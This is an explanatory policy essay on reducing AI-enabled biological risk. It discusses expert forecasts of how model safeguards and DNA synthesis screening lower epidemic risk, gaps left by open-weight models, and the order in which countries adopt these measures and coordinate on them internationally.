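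Laboratory safety receives less attention than deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without adequate safety staff. These newcomers may mean no harm but still cause an accident or fail to keep dangerous material secure. Better training and storage would reduce both dangers, whereas deterrence has no effect on accidents because they are unintentional. Training and storage measures would do little against a group with its own hidden laboratory, although accidents there could alert the authorities.

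### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent at the time, and it rose to 1.5 percent if LLMs matched a team of top virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. With stronger safeguards on proprietary models and mandatory synthesis screening, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

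On these figures, the two safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added to the annual risk, and neither would require a new scientific discovery. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years would be about 14 percent without the safeguards and 4 percent with them.

The figures are opinions about events that almost nobody has experience predicting, and no one can check an annual chance of 0.4 percent within a few years. Leading models have since reached roughly the skill level the experts were asked to imagine. But the laboratory trial published in 2026 found less uplift than specialists had expected, so the same experts might now estimate the added risk to be lower.

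The estimate also assumes that the safeguards cover the models capable enough to help an attacker. If an attacker can download an open-weight model that is nearly as capable as the proprietary ones, safeguards on proprietary models would reduce the risk by less than the experts supposed, and screening would have to provide most of the benefit. The forecast is better evidence that informed people think the two measures are worth adopting than of how much the measures would reduce the risk.

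Direct evidence is scarce for most of the other measures. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many of the safeguards it describes need more research into their effectiveness. Screening is easier to measure than deterrence through attribution, because researchers can send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many the suppliers catch. A budget based only on measured results would therefore favour screening even if deterrence were equally valuable.

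### Order of adoption and international gaps

A company can tighten a filter in days, but a monitoring network or a shared alert system could take years to set up. Some measures also depend on others. Tiered access requires a reliable way to identify scientists, and audit trails require suppliers to check them. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes how RAND and its partner organisation, Helena, brought together 15 experts in May 2026 to work out the resources, measures of success and dependencies for such projects.

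A government with a limited budget has to choose between measures that would help soon and those that might help more later. Enforcing current rules on materials and closing gaps in synthesis screening would help soonest against small groups. Disease surveillance and vaccine capacity take longer to build and cost more, but they would also protect people from attacks by states and from natural diseases. Restrictions on data are hardest to justify as a first step, because much of the data is already public and the restrictions would burden researchers immediately.

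RAND warns that several of its nine measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone. An attacker could order from a supplier in a country without screening or download a model from a developer that applies no safeguards. Sharing alerts would also be less effective, even if more American companies took part, because a foreign company may see the missing part of a pattern but have no obligation or legal right to report it.

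Measures that protect people at home depend less on foreign cooperation. A vaccine saves lives in the country that has it even if no other country buys it, and local wastewater tests can detect a disease wherever it began. Both work better with international help, because a warning from abroad gives a country more time to prepare. A country that cannot persuade others to restrict access can still reduce the damage from an attack, but an attack would be more likely.
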